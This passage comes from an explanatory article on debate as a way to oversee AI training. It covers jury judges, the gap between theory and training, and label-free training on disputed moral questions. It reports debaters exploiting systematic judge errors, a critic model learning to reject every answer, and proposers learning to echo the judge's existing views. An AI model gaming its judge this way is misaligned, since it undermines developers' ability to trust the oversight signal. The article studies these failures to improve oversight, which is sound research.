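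Known answers matter most for testing the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry about systematic mistakes. They propose comparing human judgements with the truth in subjects such as mathematics, and elsewhere checking whether the judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases. They acknowledge that results in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects and that people may have biases nobody has noticed.

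Still, the theory makes this test easier than checking whole answers. In one example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a dispute over a large change to a program ends with the question of which version of a software library is in use. An expert could answer that in minutes, while reviewing the whole change might take days. The test questions would have to come from the ends of debates, though, because debaters learn to steer toward claims that the judge gets wrong. A judge who is 99% accurate on randomly chosen claims could do much worse on those.

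### Errors that judges share

A jury might correct one judge's biases. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), which Carro and colleagues discuss, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that diverse juries may reduce this risk.

Diversity matters because extra judges help little if the same answers fool all of them, as in Zhou's experiments. But even when judges err independently, a debater who can choose where the debate ends can exploit their errors. If each of seven judges is wrong about 20% of claims, their majority is wrong about only 3%. With 20 possible final claims, the chance that the majority is wrong about at least one is 49%. Voudouris and colleagues therefore emphasize the worst claim a debater can reach more than the panel's average accuracy.

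So far, juries of language models have gained little over single judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) covers 83 answers that a decision model called Jev got wrong with high confidence. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, was the same wrong answer. Some of those 82 could be mistakes in the labels, but a jury of these four judges would have caught almost none of the rest.

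Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on debates by vote, weighted by confidence. Accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it, compared with 58% for people judging alone. They calculated this from verdicts they had already collected rather than running a separate experiment. Votes among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 54% of the time with three judges and 56% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

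Letting the judges discuss helped only when they were different models. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven and fell from 51% to 48% in panels of identical models. In identical panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In mixed panels, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, the setup closest to what Voudouris and colleagues recommend.

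### How training differs from the theory

The debates that researchers have trained on are much simpler than those in the theorems. The standard version used by Kenton and colleagues has one solution and one objection. In the notation of the 2018 paper, this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), only one step beyond a model with no opponent. The dispute never narrows to a claim the judge can easily settle, so the judge has to be right about something close to the original question.

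The judge's instructions can also lead it to incorrect verdicts. In judge-only training, Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and to mark a solution incorrect if it relied on an advanced published result without proving it. The judge had to decide which results were advanced. The rule against unproven results discourages the proposer from inventing theorems, but a correct answer can also lose because it cites a real theorem without proving it.

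Judges' mistakes also don't look random. Elasky and colleagues found that wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 conditions they examined. These results come from models before any debate training, so the proposer can exploit this tendency from the start, and training with a frozen judge will not average it out.

The evidence for equilibrium is also weaker than the theory requires. Buhl and colleagues would count the plateau in Kenton and colleagues' checkpoint matches as evidence of a local equilibrium, but training might have missed a better strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires an equilibrium in which Bob adapts fully to whatever Alice does, but the word limit on Kenton and colleagues' critic may have ruled out some of the best replies.

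If the judge could always settle the dispute, rewarding critics for every rejection would do no harm, because attacks on correct answers would fail. Before training, Elasky and colleagues' critics invented objections in only 0.8% to 1.7% of cases on visual puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. But during training, the Qwen critic learned to condemn every answer.

Prover-estimator debate gives Bob a reason not to do this. Suppose he assigns a true claim a probability of 0.2. Alice says that this is too low, the human judge confirms the claim, and she wins 0.8 from him. If he had said 0.9, she would have won only 0.1. Arnesen, Kenton, Wells and their colleagues all trained with simpler protocols, so their runs do not show whether this incentive works with language models. The incentive also depends on the judge's last ruling. If the judge wrongly rejects the claim, Bob loses less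 with 0.2 than with the honest 0.9, and training will teach him to share the judge's mistake.

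## What changes when a question has no agreed answer, as in philosophy?

The theory of debate depends on the judge being right about the last claim in a dispute. Anyone can check a claim such as whether 15 is prime, but in ethics people may still disagree about the last claim after hearing every argument, and some of them doubt that it has a right answer.

### Three reasons for a missing key

The tasks Kenton and colleagues have in mind for debate training, such as long summaries, open-ended research and value judgements, lack an answer key for different reasons.

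Sometimes experts could give the answer, but labelling costs too much. Suppose a model reviews a 5,000-line change to a program and reports that the change adds no security flaw. A good engineer could check this in about a week. Drift means the same here as in mathematics. The reviews miss more flaws, and the judge keeps accepting them. A developer can measure this drift by paying experts to check a sample of the reviews.

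Sometimes an answer exists, but nobody can check it yet. For example, a model might forecast whether a new battery material will still hold its charge after five years of use. Drift here means the forecasts become less accurate, or more confident than the evidence supports. This drift happens during training but can be detected only years later, when the model may already be retired.

For some questions, such as whether a well-off person is morally required to give money to save strangers' lives, people dispute whether there is a single right answer. If there is one, a model can drift away from it, but no expert or later event will settle whether it has. If several answers are equally defensible, the conclusion can't become false, but the arguments can still get worse. The model may cite false facts, hide a weak step, or talk people into a view they would reject on reflection.

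Many practical problems combine all three. Bailey (2025), in *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, discusses "wicked problems", such as planning for pandemics, whose outcomes nobody can verify and which have no single correct answer. An accountant can work out the cost of stockpiling masks, and in ten years we will know whether an outbreak came. But people disagree about how to weigh older people's lives against children's schooling. A developer could check the model's costs and forecasts and still not know whether its plan was right.

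### How label-free studies measure success

Several teams have trained models without an answer key in the reward, some with open-ended tasks in mind. How much we can learn about disputed questions from their results depends on who scored them.

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, used a consensus in place of a judge. Several models answer a question, criticise each other and revise, and the answer they agree on, or the majority answer if they don't agree, becomes the target. A model then earns

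reward = 2 × [matches the target] + 0.5 × [correct format] + 0.5 × e^(−length/120)

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and length is in tokens (short pieces of text). An answer that matches the target earns at least 2 whether or not it is right.

Srivastava and colleagues used the answer keys of standard benchmarks to score the trained models, but not to compute the reward. On GSM-Plus, a hard set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points across six models. They also found from the keys that models in their early debates often gave up a correct answer to copy another model's confident wrong one. This happened in 28% of debates among three copies of a small model. They reduced it by requiring a model to add a new reasoning step before changing its answer.

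On a disputed question, training toward a consensus could make a model more certain without giving it any reason to be. Suppose a model says 60% of the time that giving is required, and three copies answer independently. The majority then gives that answer about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If training makes the model match that majority, the next round starts from 65%, and after five rounds the model gives this answer 97% of the time. A model that started at 40% would end at 3%. On a mathematics problem, an answer key would show which of these changes was an improvement, but the question about giving has no agreed answer to check against.

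*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) rewards criticism that leads to better answers. Four copies of one model, each with a different persona, answer a question, rank and criticise all the answers, revise their own, and rank the revised answers. A program turns the rankings into a score for each answer. A critic's reward is the rise in score of any answer it criticised, or zero if the score falls. In one example, a critic pointed out a counting error, the revised solution's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, and the critic received a reward of 0.28.

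Sui and Hooi motivate the method with creative writing, dialogue and ethical reasoning, but their January 2026 experiments used mathematics, science and programming questions with answer keys. The keys never affected the reward, so they provided an independent way to score the results. Sui and Hooi used them to show that, on a hard mathematics contest, the process corrected 41% of wrong solutions and made 9% of correct ones wrong. The lay summary for the ICML 2026 version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* adds tests on creative writing, health advice and research planning, but does not identify who or what scored them.

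Sui and Hooi argue that the reward works because their starting models already judge well enough that peers tend to approve of better answers. That is plausible for mathematics, where they could check it, but they acknowledge that agreement among peers may not match quality on subjective tasks. Part of their reward also depends on ranking answers as the majority does, which would discourage dissent on a disputed question.

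In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) score open-ended tasks. A "challenger" model writes tasks, with ethics among the suggested topics, and gets a higher reward when a "solver" model does badly on them. A separate judge model scores the solver's responses and sets both models' rewards. The judge keeps learning during the run from pairs of responses. To decide which response in a pair is better, Chu and colleagues assume that the solver's response beats the challenger's, and that a response assembled from answers to smaller subtasks beats one written in a single pass.

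They tested these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the pairs. In the first round, Claude preferred the solver's response to the challenger's 88% of the time, but preferred the response assembled from subtasks only 21% of the time. The two kinds of pair made up equal shares of the judge's training data, so Claude agreed with about 55% of the labels in that round. From the fourth round on, Claude preferred the assembled responses more than half the time.

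For open-ended tasks, Chu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B to score general requests and Gemma 4 31B to score most of the creative writing. Neither model had set the reward, but Qwen3.6 comes from the same family as the main models they trained. On a set of general requests, the smaller trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 6% to 29%, as scored by Qwen3.6. Chu and colleagues also stopped training when average benchmark scores began to fall, so they chose the checkpoint partly using answer keys.

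Their results also show that the choice of scorer can change a conclusion. With a smaller training judge, the solver scored lower on benchmarks with checkable answers (52.6 against 54.4) but higher on open-ended ones (22.3 against 20.8). The smaller judge may really be better for open-ended tasks, or its preferences may be closer to the scorers'. Without an answer key for those tasks, we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

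| Study | What sets the reward | Who or what scores the result | Independent of the training judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Match with the debaters' consensus | Answer keys | Yes |
| Sui and Hooi, January 2026 | Rankings by copies of the same model | Answer keys | Yes |
| *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, ICML summary | Rankings by copies of the same model | Unnamed for the open-ended tasks | Unclear |
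| Chu and colleagues, checkable tasks | Separate judge, updated during training | Mainly answer keys | Yes |
| Chu and colleagues, open-ended tasks | Separate judge, updated during training | Two other language models | Partly |

The judge can even be a frozen copy of the model it trains, taken before training starts, as in *Self-Play via Co-Evolving Policies for Open-Ended Tasks* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026).

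The clearly independent scores in the table come from questions with agreed answers. On the open-ended tasks with named scorers, the scorers were other language models, and Zhou's experiments showed that wrong answers learned by training against one model can fool others. The gains Chu and colleagues report therefore mean that two other models preferred the trained model's responses. That may be close to what a user wants from a travel plan or a polite email, but it is weak evidence that a conclusion about a moral question is right.

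### Does criticism need a right answer?

A model judge may struggle to tell plausible arguments from sound ones without what Kenton and colleagues call "an objective truth anchor". A bad moral argument may never lead to a claim the judge can check by calculation.

The opposing hope is that criticism helps wherever a critic can point out a flaw, even if the question has no agreed answer. A moral argument can contain a false statistic or contradict itself, and a judge can often recognise such a flaw once a critic points it out.

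*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a way to reward useful criticism of writing. A judge compares a text before and after revision, and the critic earns 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal, and 0 if it is worse. The judge doesn't see the critique, so the critic gains nothing by making it sound impressive unless the text improves. But the judge still decides what "better" means, so a critic could earn the full reward by steering an essay toward the judge's opinions.

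A judge may become less swayed by style during training. Chu and colleagues tested their judge on pairs in which the better response was plainly written and the worse one was more elaborate, and its accuracy rose from 85% to 90% during training. This is encouraging, although the better response in each pair was already known.

Philosophy also makes it harder to recognise a bad objection. Some of Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to quibble about a problem's wording, for example by asking whether the numbers were real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, probably because a contest problem has one natural reading. In ethics, an objection about wording may be central to the question. Whether people are "required" to give depends partly on whether the word implies that those who don't give deserve blame. A judge would need some skill in philosophy to tell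 that objection from a quibble.

### A debate about giving to charity

A hypothetical debate about charitable giving shows which parts of a philosophical argument a judge can check. The proposer borrows a comparison that the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in 1972. If you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you are required to wade in, even if it ruins your shoes. The proposer then argues that a $100 gift to a health charity also saves a child's life, so you are required to give.

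The critic makes four objections. First, the charity itself estimates that saving a life costs $4,000. Second, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the two cases may differ in ways that matter. Third, the proposer said in another debate that people may keep the money they earn. Fourth, most people feel that a child in front of them has a stronger claim than a stranger far away.

The cost is a factual claim, so someone can check it against the charity's estimate and the trials behind it. If $4,000 is right, the proposer was wrong by a factor of 40. That weakens the argument, but it may still hold for people who can give $4,000 without losing anything comparable to a life.

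A judge can tell whether the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing whether the premises are true. Here the critic is right that it doesn't follow. The proposer can repair the argument by adding the premise that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. With that premise, and the claim that the cases differ in no other important way, the conclusion follows. The two sides then disagree about the added premise instead of the logic.

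A developer can also check a model's consistency without an answer key, although a consistent model can still be wrong. "You are required to give" and "you may keep the money" cannot both be right. The developer can put each claim to the model many times, in separate conversations. If the model accepts the first 70% of the time, it should accept the second at most 30% of the time. If it accepts the second 60% of the time, at least 30 points of that come from the wording or the context. Any rewording must keep the question the same, though. Moving the child further away, for example, would change the thing in dispute.

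The last objection mixes a factual claim with a moral one. A survey can establish how many people feel that a nearby child has a stronger claim to help, but not how much that feeling should count. One philosopher may take it as evidence that distance matters, another may dismiss it as a habit from a time when nobody could help people far away, and both may have their facts and logic right.

| Part of the argument | What someone can check | What remains open |
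|---|---|---|
| "A $100 gift saves a life" | The charity's estimate and the evidence behind it | Ordinary uncertainty about the estimate |
| "So you are required to give" | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises | Whether the premises are true |
| The proposer's answers in other debates | Whether they contradict each other | Which of two conflicting answers to give up |
| "A nearby child has a stronger claim" | Whether most people feel this | How much the feeling should count |

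Good play narrowed the prime-counting debate to a single number that the judge could factor. It narrows this debate too, but it ends with a premise about distance that the judge has to weigh without a way to check it. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they treat the human verdict on the final claim as correct by definition.

A developer could still track the first three rows during training by sampling debates and counting false facts, invalid steps and contradictions. If any of these became more common, the arguments would be getting worse, whatever the right conclusion is, but the conclusions could still drift even if all three became rarer. Once the critic catches every false statistic, the proposer has to win in other ways, such as learning which intuitions sway the judge.

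### Two judges with opposite views

If the judge's own intuition decides the last step, the debaters may learn to argue for what the judge already believes. A developer could test this by training the same starting model twice, with the same questions and settings but a different judge each time, where the two judges start with opposite views. None of the training runs described so far made this comparison.

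Suppose that, before any debate, one judge says that giving is required 80% of the time and the other says so 20% of the time. The proposer chooses which answer to defend. After training, the developer asks each proposer for its conclusion many times and calculates

judge-following = (difference between the proposers' conclusions) / (difference between the judges' starting views)

The table gives three invented results.

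| Result | "Required", trained before the judge who favours giving | "Required", trained before the judge who does not | Judge-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions follow the judge | 95% | 10% | 85/60 = 1.4 |
| Conclusions partly follow the judge | 70% | 40% | 30/60 = 0.5 |
| Conclusions converge | 62% | 58% | 4/60 = 0.07 |

The value can exceed 1 because training magnifies a small preference. If a judge accepts 55% of arguments for giving and 45% of arguments against, arguments for giving receive more reward on average. Training makes them more common until the proposer rarely argues anything else.

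A value near 1 or above would mean that we can learn little from the proposer's conclusion except which judge trained it. A low value is harder to interpret, because the arguments may have overcome the judges' starting views, the training may have been too weak to change the proposer, or the judges may share a bias that pushes both runs toward the same conclusion. Judges from different developers, or people who really hold opposite views, would make a stronger test than two copies of one model with opposite instructions, because the copies would be alike in almost every other way. Even then, both proposers could settle on the same persuasive mistake.

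The test needs two controls. One is a second training run with each judge, since runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different results. The other is a set of questions with known answers, on which the developer gives the judges opposite beliefs. Good debate training should lead both proposers to the truth on these questions, but a judge that never changes its mind rewards debaters for agreeing with it. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this may be a problem, because most of their model judges barely improved after a debate, though many had started with mistaken beliefs.

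The developer could also assign the sides, as Arnesen and colleagues did, so that the proposer cannot choose the answer the judge prefers. The developer would then measure how far the judges' verdicts move. If two judges' verdicts are 60 points apart before they read the debates and 20 points apart afterwards, the arguments changed at least one judge's mind. If the verdicts are still 60 points apart, the debates probably gave neither judge much reason to reconsider.

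A proposer is sometimes right to adapt its answer to the judge. When someone asks how to divide their donations between medical research and animal shelters, the best answer depends on what they care about, so a proposer may reasonably recommend more for the shelters to a judge who cares more about animals. It should not recommend more for a charity because the judge wrongly believes that the charity can save a life for $100. That belief can be checked against an answer key, even though the question about giving has none. The developer should therefore vary the judges' values and their factual beliefs separately.
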